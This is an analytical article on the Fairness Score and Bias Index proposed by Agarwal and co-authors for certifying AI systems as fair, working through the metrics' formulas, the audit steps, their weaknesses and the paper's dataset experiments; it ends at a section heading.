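# The Fairness Score paper of Avinash Agarwal and co-authors: a metric and audit procedure for certifying AI systems as fair

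## What the paper proposes and the fairness measures it uses

The Fairness Score is a single number that measures how evenly an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats different groups of people, such as women and men. A perfectly even system scores 1. Avinash Agarwal, Harsh Agarwal and Nihaarika Agarwal (2022) proposed the score in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*. They also proposed the Bias Index, which covers one characteristic at a time, and a twelve-step audit that can end in a certificate.

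Avinash Agarwal is an official at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications. The preprint lists Harsh Agarwal at the software company Adobe and Nihaarika Agarwal at the Manipal Institute of Technology. TEC later built a voluntary national standard around the two numbers, which is the main reason the paper still matters.

### The preprint and the journal version

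The three authors posted the preprint to arXiv on 10 January 2022, though the PDF is dated 19 January. *AI and Ethics* published its version online later that year and in volume 3, pages 267–279, in 2023, according to Avinash Agarwal's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography.

The preprint and journal versions differ mainly in scope. The preprint's abstract offers a score for "a data-driven AI system", which could mean almost anything that learns from data. The journal abstract limits the claim to supervised learning, in which a developer trains a system on examples labelled with the correct answer. The narrower claim fits the method better because three of the paper's five fairness measures compare a system's answers with correct ones, and a program that sorts customers into clusters, for example, has no correct answers to compare with.

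Later restatements suggest that the substance has not changed. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (Avinash Agarwal and Harsh Agarwal, December 2022), a follow-up to the preprint, repeats its results on a set of German loan records to the fourth decimal. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026), which describes a web-based tool for audits under the TEC standard, gives the two composite formulas in the same form as the preprint. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes* (Arthur, Yussif and colleagues, 2026) repeats the pass marks unchanged.

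### The case for an outside auditor

Suppose a bank wants to buy a program that predicts which loan applicants will repay. The developer says the program is fair, but the bank has little way of checking, since the developer holds the training data and chose the definition of "fair". Hiring an auditor solves only part of the problem, because researchers have defined fairness in many incompatible ways. One auditor might pass the program on one measure while a second fails it on another, without either making an error. The bank would also have no basis for comparing the program with a rival product examined by a different auditor.

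The paper proposes that a third party check AI systems for fairness, and that every auditor follow the same procedure and report on the same scale. Agarwal and Agarwal want the scale to give one figure for the whole system, built from the individual fairness measures but not tied to any particular set of them. They expect governments to use a certificate as an eligibility criterion when they buy AI systems. They would also accept an in-house audit by a team that had no part in building the model. This weakens the argument somewhat, because the bank would again be relying on the developer's word, even though it came from a different department.

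The authors compare their proposal to a website security audit, in which the site's owner brings in an outside specialist to test the site against known weaknesses, such as those published by OWASP, a non-profit body for software security. The owner then gets a report in a form that other people recognise.

The analogy works well for who does what, but less well for what the auditor is looking for. Two competent testers should agree on whether a website lets an intruder slip commands into its database. Whether a ten-point gap between men's and women's approval rates is unfair depends on the system's purpose and on how much of a gap people will tolerate. Agarwal and Agarwal acknowledge that tolerance for bias varies by case and region, and that the idea of fairness itself varies by culture. A common procedure can get auditors to calculate the same gap, but it can't settle how large a gap is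 acceptable.

*Fairness Score and Process Standardization* also excludes recommendations for corrective action from the audit. A developer whose system fails learns how large the bias is and which characteristic it affects most, but has to work out the remedy alone. This is probably the right division of labour, because a certifier who recommended remedies would then have to judge the results of their own advice.

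### What the auditor compares

A supervised-learning system starts from past cases. For the bank, each case is a former applicant with some details (income, savings, age) and a label, "good risk" or "bad risk". The developer splits the cases into training data and test data. The model learns the link between details and labels from the training data. The developer then runs it on the test data, which it has not seen, and compares its predictions with the labels. Agarwal and Agarwal point out that if the split produces a skewed training set, the model will be biased, whereas a skewed test set doesn't change the model but makes its test results misleading.

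A protected attribute is a characteristic on which decisions should not unfairly depend, such as gender, race, caste or religion. The list changes with the application. For example, Agarwal and Agarwal say an auditor would protect gender in a recruitment system but not in one that forecasts breast cancer. For each protected attribute, the auditor divides people into a privileged group, which the auditor assumes the system favours, and an unprivileged group.

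There are two main ways to judge whether a system is fair. Group fairness compares rates between groups, such as how often women and men get loans, or how often creditworthy women and creditworthy men do. Individual fairness requires that two applicants with similar finances get similar answers. A lender that chose male borrowers carefully and approved the same share of women by lottery would have equal approval rates but violate individual fairness, because women with similar finances could get different answers. The paper scores only group fairness, so a high Fairness Score is no evidence that similar people get similar treatment.

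### The five measures

An invented lender shows how the measures work. It has records of 1,500 past applicants, trains a model on 1,200 of them and keeps 300 for testing. Men are the privileged group and women the unprivileged group. The favourable outcome is being rated a good risk.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: all applicants | 800 | 400 |
| Training data: labelled good risks | 600 | 240 |
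| Test data: truly good risks | 150 | 60 |
| Truly good risks whom the model rates good | 135 | 48 |
| Test data: truly bad risks | 50 | 40 |
| Truly bad risks whom the model rates good | 15 | 6 |

In the formulas, Y is the label, Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the model's prediction, and 1 is the favourable outcome. P(Y = 1 | privileged) is the share of the privileged group with a favourable label.

**Statistical Parity Difference (SPD)** subtracts one group's rate of favourable outcomes from the other's. Its ideal value is 0.

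SPD = P(Y = 1 | unprivileged) − P(Y = 1 | privileged)

The women's rate is 240/400 = 0.60 and the men's is 600/800 = 0.75, so SPD = 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15.

**Disparate Impact (DI)** divides the same two rates, and its ideal value is 1.

DI = P(Y = 1 | unprivileged) / P(Y = 1 | privileged)

Here DI = 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. Women in the records carry the "good risk" label four-fifths as often as men.

Both calculations use only the training labels, while the other three measures use the model's predictions on the test data.

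**Equal Opportunity Difference (EOD)** is the difference between groups in how often the model gives the favourable outcome to people who deserve it. The ideal value is 0.

EOD = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, privileged) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, unprivileged)

The model recognises 135 of the 150 creditworthy men (0.90) and 48 of the 60 creditworthy women (0.80), which gives an EOD of 0.10.

**Equal Mis-Opportunity Difference (EMOD)** makes the same comparison among people who do not deserve the favourable outcome. Again the ideal is 0.

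EMOD = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, privileged) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, unprivileged)

The model wrongly passes 15 of the 50 bad risks among the men (0.30) and 6 of the 40 among the women (0.15), so EMOD is 0.15. These mistakes benefit the applicant, and bad-risk men get them at twice the rate of bad-risk women.

**Average Odds Difference (AOD)** averages the two gaps, but the paper subtracts in the opposite order, unprivileged minus privileged. The ideal AOD is also 0.

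AOD = ½ × {[P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, unprivileged) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, privileged)] + [P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, unprivileged) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, privileged)]}

For the lender, AOD = ½ × [(0.80 − 0.90) + (0.15 − 0.30)] = −0.125. The preprint omits the sum over the two values of Y from this formula, which must be a slip, since without the sum there is nothing to average. With the sum restored, AOD is always minus the average of EOD and EMOD, so it adds no new information about the model. It can also hide disparities, because an EOD of 0.10 and an EMOD of −0.10 would give a perfect AOD of 0.

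Agarwal and Agarwal cite a 2018 account by Chowdhury and Mulani of several American lenders that relied on biased training data. The biased data led these lenders to grant loans to ineligible white applicants, the kind of error EMOD covers, and to turn down many eligible African Americans, the kind EOD covers.

### Labels or predictions

The paper calculates SPD and DI from the training labels, but many researchers calculate them from a model's predictions, so a reader who knows the terms from elsewhere can easily misread the paper's figures. In the example, the model rates 150 of the 200 men in the test data as good risks (0.75) but only 54 of the 100 women (0.54). Calculated from those predictions, SPD would be −0.21 and DI would be 0.72, both worse than the −0.15 and 0.80 in the training labels. The paper's SPD and DI don't reflect this wider gap, and they would stay the same even if the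 lender switched to a model that turned down every woman. That switch would raise EOD from 0.10 to 0.90.

Conversely, a model that matched every label in the test data would have an EOD, EMOD and AOD of 0, while SPD stayed at −0.15. Whether that −0.15 indicates unfairness depends on where the labels came from, which none of the five formulas takes into account. If the labels record who repaid, the gap may reflect a real difference in repayment, whatever its causes. But if they record a loan officer's opinion of each applicant, the gap may reflect the officer's prejudice. EOD and EMOD would then be unreliable too, because "truly good risk" only means "labelled a good risk".

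There is still a reasonable argument for looking at labels, because models learn whatever pattern their training data holds. Agarwal and Agarwal advise checking both the training data and the model's outcomes on the test data. The 2022 paper's five measures cover both, but there is a risk that people will quote its SPD or DI as if it described the model's behaviour.

Later work by Prakash and colleagues, including Avinash Agarwal, departs from the 2022 definitions by calculating SPD and DI from predictions and putting the privileged group first. For the invented lender, that would change SPD to +0.21 and DI to 0.75/0.54, or about 1.39. Reversing the order changes only the sign of SPD, but it also changes how far DI is from its ideal value of 1. The original DI of 0.72 is 0.28 away, while 1.39 is 0.39 away, so an auditor using the later convention would report a larger bias from the same predictions.

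Arthur and colleagues also calculate DI from predictions, and they define EOD and EMOD as unprivileged minus privileged. However, they describe a positive EOD as an advantage for the privileged group, which contradicts their formula. They report an EOD of −0.217 for their classifier on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, with gender as the protected attribute. Under their formula, this means the classifier misses a larger share of high earners in the unprivileged group, but under their explanation it would mean the classifier favours that group. Anyone comparing published values needs to check the order of subtraction first.

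The preprint says that the model for the German loan records was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Agarwal and Agarwal call it logistic regression, a much simpler method that weighs the applicant's details in one equation, yet they report the same results for the attribute "Sex", with a DI of 0.8816 and an EMOD of 0.1333. The DI would match under any model because it is calculated from the labels. But EMOD depends on the predictions, and two such different methods would be unlikely to produce the same value to four decimals. Most likely there was only one model, and one of the two papers misnames it.

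## Calculating the Bias Index and the Fairness Score

The five measures leave the auditor with five numbers for each protected attribute. The Bias Index (BI) reduces them to one, based on how far each number is from its ideal value:

BI_i = √[ (1/n) × Σ_j (M_ij − M′_j)² ]

Here i is the protected attribute, such as race, and n is the number of measures. M_ij is the value of measure j for attribute i, and M′_j is that measure's ideal value, which is 1 for DI and 0 for the other four. The auditor squares each measure's deviation from its ideal value, averages the squares over all n measures and takes the square root. Squaring removes the minus signs and gives large deviations extra weight.

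The Fairness Score (FS) does the same across attributes and subtracts the result from 1:

FS = 1 − √[ (1/m) × Σ_i BI_i² ]

The sum runs from i = 1 to m, where m is the number of protected attributes. A BI of up to 0.1 counts as unbiased, and an FS of at least 0.9 counts as fair. If every attribute is assessed with the same measures, the auditor can combine the two steps, and FS is 1 minus the root mean square of all the deviations.

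### The Adult dataset, worked through

The 2022 paper tests the formulas on the Adult income data from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), where the favourable outcome is an income above $50,000 a year. These are its figures for race, with the arithmetic added:

| Measure | Value | Deviation from ideal | Deviation squared | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | −0.1019 | −0.1019 | 0.01038 | 6.0% |
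| DI | 0.5990 | −0.4010 | 0.16080 | 92.5% |
| EOD | 0.0052 | 0.0052 | 0.00003 | under 0.1% |
| EMOD | 0.0443 | 0.0443 | 0.00196 | 1.1% |
| AOD | −0.0247 | −0.0247 | 0.00061 | 0.4% |

The squares add up to 0.17378. Dividing by five gives 0.03476, and the square root is 0.1864, the published BI for race. The indexes for gender and marital status are 0.3114 and 0.4948, so

FS = 1 − √[(0.1864² + 0.3114² + 0.4948²)/3] = 1 − √0.1255 = 0.6457.

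DI accounts for over 90% of the squared deviation for race. For marital status, the squared deviations add up to 5 × 0.4948² = 1.224. DI is 0.1429, so it contributes 0.8571² = 0.735, or 60% of the total. For gender, the total is 5 × 0.3114² = 0.485. About 11% of the women and 30% of the men in the public dataset have the high-income label, so DI is near 0.36 and contributes roughly 84% of the total.

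DI and SPD compare the same two rates, but DI dominates because its deviation is the SPD gap divided by the privileged group's rate. In Adult that rate is about 0.25 (0.1019/0.4010), so DI's deviation is about four times SPD's, and its square is more than fifteen times as large.

The same gap in percentage points therefore raises the BI more when the favourable outcome is rare. Suppose two systems have equal error rates for both groups. In the first system's data, 90% of men and 80% of women have the favourable label, so DI is 0.889 and BI is √[(0.10² + 0.111²)/5] = 0.067, which passes. In the second system's data, the rates are 25% and 15%, so DI is 0.60 and BI is √[(0.10² + 0.40²)/5] = 0.184, which clearly fails. The second gap is arguably worse, since the women are 40% less likely than the men to have the favourable label, but that judgement is implicit in the formula rather than left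 to the auditor.

### Swapping the groups

DI can't fall below 0, so its deviation is at most 1 when the unprivileged group has the lower rate. The deviation has no upper limit when that group has the higher rate. The auditor decides which group is privileged, which isn't always obvious. For example, an employer might favour married men and unmarried women.

For marital status in Adult, swapping the labels changes neither the data nor the model, but it turns DI from 0.1429 into 1/0.1429, or about 7. The other four measures only change sign, so their squares still add up to 1.224 − 0.735 = 0.489. DI's squared deviation rises from 0.735 to 35.975, and BI becomes √[(0.489 + 35.975)/5] = 2.70. A score based on marital status alone would fall from 1 − 0.4948 = 0.505 to 1 − 2.70 = −1.70, and the three-attribute score would fall from 0.6457 to about −0.57.

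The problem is very small near parity, because inverting a DI of 0.95 gives 1.053, which changes the deviation from 1 only from 0.05 to 0.053. It matters most for badly biased systems and for systems that favour the group the auditor assumed was disadvantaged.

Other researchers have used forms of the ratio that avoid this. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) expresses DI as a logarithm, so that 0.1429 and 7 become −1.95 and +1.95, equally far from the ideal of 0. But the logarithm also has no upper limit, so a score that used it could still be negative. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) compares each group's rates of favourable and unfavourable outcomes with the whole population's and keeps the smallest ratio, which always lies between 0 and 1. The simplest fix for the Bias Index would be to always divide the smaller rate by the larger.

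### Five measures of three gaps

The index's five terms measure only three separate gaps, because SPD and DI describe the same gap in labels and AOD is the average of EOD and EMOD. For race in the Adult dataset, −(0.0052 + 0.0443)/2 matches the published AOD of −0.0247 to within rounding.

Including AOD also means that the index treats some patterns of error more leniently than others. Take two models with equal labels in the training data, so that SPD is 0 and DI is 1:

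- The first has an EOD of 0.14 and an EMOD of 0.14. It is more generous to men throughout, whether or not they deserve the favourable outcome. AOD is −0.14, and BI is √[(3 × 0.14²)/5] = 0.108.
- The second has an EOD of 0.14 and an EMOD of −0.14. It misses more of the women who deserve the favourable outcome and wrongly passes more of those who don't. AOD is 0, and BI is √[(2 × 0.14²)/5] = 0.089.

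The first model fails the 0.1 mark and the second passes, although the gaps are the same size. The second model is worse at distinguishing women who will repay from those who won't, which is no less serious a fault in a lender. If the auditor dropped AOD and averaged the other four measures, both models would get 0.099.

### Diluting a biased attribute

In one run, the researchers resampled the Adult data so that marital-status groups had equal rates of favourable outcomes. The system then had a Fairness Score of 0.8909, just below the 0.9 pass mark, and a Bias Index of 0.1646 for race.

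Suppose the auditor adds a fourth protected attribute on which the system shows no bias. The squared indexes for the original three attributes still add up to 3 × (1 − 0.8909)² = 0.0357. Dividing by four instead of three gives 0.00893, whose square root is 0.0945, so the score rises to 0.9055. The system now passes, even though its treatment of racial groups has not changed.

More generally, a system audited on m attributes but biased on only one passes as long as that attribute's BI is no more than 0.1 × √m. The limit is 0.20 with four attributes and 0.30 with nine, three times what the paper accepts for a single attribute. A developer who helps choose the attributes therefore has a reason to add more. Even if nobody manipulates the list, two lenders can't compare scores if one was audited on three attributes and the other on six.

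The root mean square gives the worst attribute more influence than a plain average would. For the three original indexes, the root mean square gives a score of 0.6457, while a plain average would give 0.669. Scoring the system by its worst attribute alone would give 0.505, and adding less biased attributes could not raise that score.

### Women of one race

Adding more attributes to the list still doesn't measure bias against people who belong to two groups at once. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a population divided evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that gives the favourable outcome only to black men and white women. Half of each gender and half of each race receive it. If the true labels are random and independent of both attributes, all five measures are at their ideal values for race and for gender, and the Fairness Score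 is a perfect 1, even though the classifier rejects every black woman and every white man.

An auditor could catch this by adding "black women against everyone else" as a third attribute. No black woman gets the favourable outcome, while two-thirds of everyone else do, so EOD and EMOD are both 0.667 and AOD is −0.667. BI for the new attribute is √[(3 × 0.667²)/5] = 0.516, and the score drops from 1 to 1 − 0.516/√3 = 0.70.

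Kearns and colleagues also found such violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments showed that common bias-reduction techniques often satisfy fairness constraints on single attributes but leave substantial violations in groups defined by combinations of attributes.

Checking every combination is hard because the number of groups multiplies with each attribute. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a rich class of subgroups for a violation is computationally hard in the worst case, though standard learning methods can often do it in practice. The groups also get small. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset on whether defendants reoffend. The test set had seven Asian defendants and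 one Native American, and one model's gap in error rates was 1.000, the largest possible, but only 0.296 without those two groups.

The Bias Index does not account for sampling uncertainty. An EOD of 0.14 counts the same whether it comes from 50,000 people or 50. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing a single estimate with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify groups too small to support any verdict. An auditor could add these tests without changing either formula, and should do so before reporting on combined groups.

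### What a score of 1 requires

A model gets a perfect score only if its error rates are equal for the two groups in each pair and those groups have equal rates of favourable labels in the training data.

Suppose the invented lender from the previous section had a model that never made a mistake. Its SPD would still be −0.15 and its DI 0.80, so BI would be √[(0.15² + 0.20²)/5] = 0.112. The score on gender alone would be 0.888, and the model would fail the audit.

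The effect is stronger in Adult. Replacing the original model with a perfect one would lower BI for race only from 0.1864 to √[(0.01038 + 0.16080)/5] = 0.1850. For marital status, DI alone keeps BI at or above √(0.735/5) = 0.383. Even with no gender bias, a model trained on these records could have a Fairness Score of no more than about 0.75, so a developer who wants a certificate has to change the data.

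Avinash Agarwal and his co-authors say that equality should match "ground reality". That principle is sensible, but their formulas don't implement it, because they fix the ideal values at 0 and 1 whatever the real rates are. The notation would allow other ideal values. If the auditor had good evidence that 75% of men and 60% of women repay, the ideal SPD could be −0.15 and the ideal DI 0.80, and the flawless model would score 1. But someone would have to establish the true rates and decide whether the difference between them results from discrimination. If it does, the adjusted ideal would build that discrimination into the standard.

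*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a theorem about three fairness conditions. The first is calibration, which means that if the system gives a set of people a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of them do repay, in each group separately. The second is that people who truly repay get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't repay also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning equal shares of people who truly repay. The theorem does not by itself show that a perfect Fairness Score is mathematically impossible.

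The Fairness Score doesn't include calibration, so the theorem does not show that the score's five measures conflict. With yes-or-no predictions, the theorem's other two conditions correspond to an EOD and an EMOD of 0, and a model can meet both while base rates differ, as the flawless model does. The label-based SPD and DI require equal base rates in the training data, which is one of the theorem's two exceptions, so a score of 1 is possible only with such data.

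Kleinberg and colleagues make a separate remark that matters more for anyone who calculates SPD from predictions. Let t be the share of good risks the lender's model approves and f the share of bad risks it approves, each the same for men and women. The approval rates are 0.75t + 0.25f for men and 0.60t + 0.40f for women, so the gap is 0.15 × (t − f). This gap is zero only if t equals f, which means the model approves good and bad risks equally often and is useless. No useful model can therefore get a perfect score with this version of SPD when base rates are unequal.

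Experiments show this tension too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* compares two kinds of correction, one for gaps in error rates and the other for gaps in approval rates. For one model of student outcomes, the first cut its target gap by 64% and the second cut its own by 9%. For a model trained on MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, the figures were 12% and 81%. An average of the two gaps would not show which one a developer had reduced.

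### The case for a single score

Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, defend using both numbers on the grounds that the Bias Index shows developers which attribute to target, while the Fairness Score lets other people judge the system "at a glance". This reasonably answers part of the dilution problem, because anyone who sees a Bias Index of 0.1646 for race next to a Fairness Score of 0.9055 will know where to look. But it depends on buyers reading past the Fairness Score, which a certificate is largely meant to make unnecessary.

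*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney, 2025) offers a more theoretical defence of adding measures together. Kinney starts from the modest principle that two uncertain prospects that are equally good on every measure should be equally good overall, and derives from it that overall value must be a weighted sum of the values a person places on each measure. The Bias Index roughly fits this form, because ranking systems by BI is the same as ranking them by the equally weighted sum of their squared deviations.

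But Kinney treats weights, even equal ones, as value judgements that people should debate. Kinney also warns that, unless the weights compensate, a measure with a wide range can dominate the others, as DI does in the Adult dataset.

A familiar objection to totals is that they can conceal one terrible result. Kinney replies that fairness measures aren't people, so trading one against another wrongs nobody, but concedes that the objection has force when what is being totaled is people's well-being. I think this reply defends the Bias Index much better than the Fairness Score, because the Fairness Score lets good treatment of women make up for bad treatment of a racial minority.

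### Comparing scores built from different measures

The paper allows auditors to substitute other measures for the five. This makes sense, because the right measure depends on the use. In *I think this is fair* (2025), most of the stakeholders who assessed a system's fairness chose different measures for different attributes. The trouble is that substitution undermines the common scale. Here is BI for race in Adult, calculated from the same published values with different selections:

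| Measures included | Calculation | BI for race |
|---|---|---|
| SPD and DI | √(0.17118/2) | 0.293 |
| All five | √(0.17378/5) | 0.186 |
| All except DI | √(0.01298/4) | 0.057 |
| EOD, EMOD and AOD | √(0.00260/3) | 0.029 |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, and two of the four selections pass. Each selection is defensible, since an auditor who cares about what the model does would choose the last and one who worries about skewed training data would choose the first.

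*I think this is fair* suggests converting all measures to a common range and direction before comparing thresholds. That would stop DI from dominating the other measures, but the first row would still describe the data and the last row the model. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) instead uses an index of how much each pair of measures differs in its values and in its ranking of the groups. If a similar index were printed beside the Fairness Score, a buyer could at least see that the choice of measures had decided the result.

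Published scores differ in their formulas and baselines as well as their measures. Arthur and colleagues print a Fairness Score formula without the sum over attributes, which makes it 1 minus a single Bias Index. On the original Adult figures, that version would give 0.69 for gender and 0.51 for marital status, compared with 0.6457 for the system as a whole. Prakash and colleagues measure deviations from a baseline model instead of from ideal values. Two scores are comparable only if the auditors used the same formula, measures, protected attributes and group order, and took SPD and DI from the same source, either labels or predictions. Kinney adds that such totals are useful mainly for comparing systems under fixed weights, and that the value for one system on its own means very little. Certifying a system against a fixed pass mark of 0.9 relies on that value.

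## Carrying out the audit and what the paper's seven tests show

An auditor calculates the Fairness Score at step 9 of 12. Several choices made before then can move the score across the 0.9 mark, and *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* mostly leaves open who should make them.

### Attributes, groups and tolerance (steps 1 to 3)

In step 1 the auditor identifies the protected attributes in the dataset, so the audit can cover only attributes that the developer recorded. If a lender's files have no column for religion, the auditor can't check for religious bias, although the model may pick up religion from an applicant's neighbourhood.

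Leaving an attribute off the list can change the verdict. After the researchers balanced the Adult income data for marital status, the score was 0.8909, and race was the only attribute with a Bias Index above 0.1. An auditor who ignored race would have reported a score of 1 − √[(0.0687² + 0.0627²)/2] = 0.934, a clear pass. Omitting a biased attribute is a simpler way to game the score than padding the list with unbiased ones, and it works better.

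Step 2 is to divide people into a privileged and an unprivileged group. For race in Adult, the researchers compared white people with everyone else. In the public dataset, about 25% of white people have the high-income label, compared with about 27% of Asian and Pacific Islander people and 12% of black people. Combining all the non-white groups gives a DI of 0.599, but comparing only black people with white people would give roughly 0.48, so the broader group understates the skew against black people.

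Agarwal and his co-authors admit that the choice of groups "can be manipulated to give a favourable result". They also ask who should choose the protected attributes, but leave both problems to later research. The obvious solution is for a regulator to set the attributes and groups for each kind of system before any audit begins.

In step 3 the auditor sets the tolerance band, which is how far a measure may be from its ideal value. The paper uses ±0.1. It recommends a fixed band so that results are comparable, but also a narrower band where bias is intolerable and a wider one where bias matters little. A developer is likely to argue for the wider band, but the auditor sets the band before seeing any results, which makes it harder to widen it to fit them.

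### Data and predictions (steps 4 to 8)

In step 4 the auditor calculates SPD and DI from the training labels and checks them against the band. Step 5 is to train the system. This is odd for a finished product, because an auditor who trains a new copy may certify a slightly different model from the one on sale.

The auditor then runs the system on test data (step 6), calculates EOD, EMOD and AOD (step 7) and plots them against the band (step 8). The paper doesn't specify who supplies the test data. If the developer does, it could split the records at random twenty times and hand over the split with the smallest gaps.

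Developers of hiring software already do something similar. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) describes firms that test a model for gaps in selection rates, remove the data that contribute to the gaps, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. The firms call this a good-faith effort, but it can also be a way to avoid lawsuits without addressing the underlying harm.

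### Scoring, certifying and recertifying (steps 9 to 12)

The auditor calculates the Bias Indexes and the Fairness Score in step 9 and can issue a certificate in step 10, "based on the above observations". Those observations can conflict. When the researchers balanced the German Credit data for sex, EMOD was 0.1670, well outside the band in step 7, but the Bias Index of 0.0864 and the Fairness Score of 0.9136 both passed. The paper has no rule for which result should take precedence.

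The Bias Index is a more lenient test than requiring every measure to be within ±0.1. If every measure is within that range, the index can't exceed 0.1, but the index can be 0.1 even when EMOD is 0.20, if the other gaps are small.

Step 11 deals with developers who won't share their training data. The auditor skips steps 4 and 5, uses a test dataset that is close to unbiased, and notes on the certificate that SPD and DI were not checked. Agarwal and his co-authors suggest that the law could require developers to share the data for some uses.

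An unbiased test dataset is a weak substitute because EOD and EMOD only compare people with the same label. Removing half of the creditworthy men at random would change the dataset's balance, but the model would still classify about the same share of the remaining ones as creditworthy.

Step 12 is periodic recertification, since a system that keeps learning may acquire new biases. It is also the only step likely to catch a developer or buyer using the system on people it was not designed for, which the paper lists as a cause of bias. The paper doesn't specify how often to recertify or whether a certificate lapses when the developer updates the model.

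### The pass marks and the four-fifths rule

The authors justify their pass marks, a BI of up to 0.1 and an FS of at least 0.9, by citing the US four-fifths rule. The rule comes from hiring guidelines that several federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the current text from the EEOC (2024), which enforces US employment discrimination law, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The authors read this as a 20% tolerance and set their own marks at 10%, without explaining why they halved it.

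A bigger problem is that the rule concerns one ratio, while the Bias Index is an average over five measures. Suppose an employer's records show that it hired 10% of male applicants and 7.8% of female applicants, and a model trained on those records has equal error rates for both. DI is 0.78, which breaks the four-fifths rule. SPD is −0.022 and the other measures are 0, so

BI = √[(0.022² + 0.22²)/5] = 0.099,

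which passes. The reverse can happen too. The original German Credit data have a DI of 0.8816, comfortably within the rule, but the system fails with a score of 0.8963.

The rule also has a more limited purpose than a certificate. Raghavan and Kim explain that it has never been the legal test for discrimination. Federal agencies used it to decide which hiring practices to investigate, and courts have treated it as a rule of thumb. An employer that falls below the threshold can still defend its practice as job-related and necessary, and meeting the threshold doesn't rule out a claim. The paper uses this screening rule to support a final verdict on whether a system is fair.

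Unlike the Bias Index, the EEOC's text also allows for small numbers. Raghavan and Kim give the example of two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. The first has 100 applicants of each sex, and the second has only ten, so it hires three men and two women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men instead.

The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November 2026, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The ban on unjustified disparate impact would remain because it is in a statute.

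### The seven runs

The researchers tried their method on three public datasets: Adult, German Credit, and Health Insurance Cross-Sell Prediction, which records whether an insurer's health insurance customers were interested in vehicle insurance. In each run, they trained a random forest on 85% of the records, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest.

Three runs used the original data and four used balanced data. For Adult, the researchers balanced the groups by undersampling, which discards records at random, and by SMOTENC, which creates artificial records by blending similar real ones.

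| Run | Published Fairness Score | Score from predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 0.6457 | 0.794 |
| Adult, balanced for gender | 0.7025 | 0.796 |
| Adult, balanced for race | 0.6508 | 0.758 |
| Adult, balanced for marital status | 0.8909 | 0.932 |
| German Credit, original | 0.8963 | 0.896 |
| German Credit, balanced for sex | 0.9136 | 0.888 |
| Health Insurance, original | 0.8878 | 0.991 |

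The last column gives the score recalculated without SPD and DI, as an auditor would do under step 11. For the original Adult data, the squares of EOD, EMOD and AOD add up to 0.0026 for race, 0.0373 for gender and 0.3429 for marital status, so the score is 1 − √(0.3828/9) = 0.794. The other rows use the same method.

Only one run passes on the published scores. Without the training-data measures, that run fails and two others pass.

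The tests show that the Bias Index can detect both a large gap and a real improvement. Marital status had by far the worst index in the original Adult data. After balancing, its EOD fell from 0.4123 to almost zero and its EMOD from 0.2509 to 0.1256, so the model itself treated the marital-status groups much more evenly.

Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that the experiments validate the score, the index and the procedure, because all three correctly assess whether a model is fair. This reasoning is partly circular, since balancing an attribute sets its SPD to 0 and its DI to 1, so two of the five measures improve whatever the model does.

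The published index for the balanced attribute fell in all four balanced runs. On predictions alone, it fell in only two:

| Balanced attribute | BI from predictions, before | BI from predictions, after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (Adult) | 0.111 | 0.058 |
| Marital status (Adult) | 0.338 | 0.081 |
| Race (Adult) | 0.029 | 0.063 |
| Sex (German Credit) | 0.104 | 0.112 |

The seven tests also do not show whether the procedure makes audits consistent, which was the reason for standardising it. That would require at least two auditors to assess the same system independently and compare their results. In these tests, one team made every choice and used the same type of model throughout.

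### Does balancing one attribute help the others?

The researchers report that balancing the Adult data for one attribute also tends to reduce bias in the others. Their Bias Indexes give this only limited support:

| Adult data | Race | Gender | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1864 | 0.3114 | 0.4948 |
| Balanced for gender | 0.2005 | 0.0449 | 0.4725 |
| Balanced for race | 0.0487 | 0.3038 | 0.5208 |
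| Balanced for marital status | 0.1646 | 0.0687 | 0.0627 |

Balancing one attribute reduced bias on another in four of six cases and increased it in two. Racial bias increased after gender balancing, and marital status bias increased after race balancing. The only large reduction was in gender bias, after the researchers balanced marital status. This is probably because about 60% of the men in Adult are married but only about 15% of the women, so much of the income gap between men and women is also a gap between married and unmarried people. Developers working with other data may not see a similar benefit.

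For gender in the last row, the paper reports an SPD of +0.0380 and a DI of 0.8881. These can't both be right, because the SPD means that women had the higher rate of favourable outcomes and the DI means that men did. If the error is only in the sign of the SPD, it doesn't affect the index, which squares every deviation.

### German Credit passes after balancing

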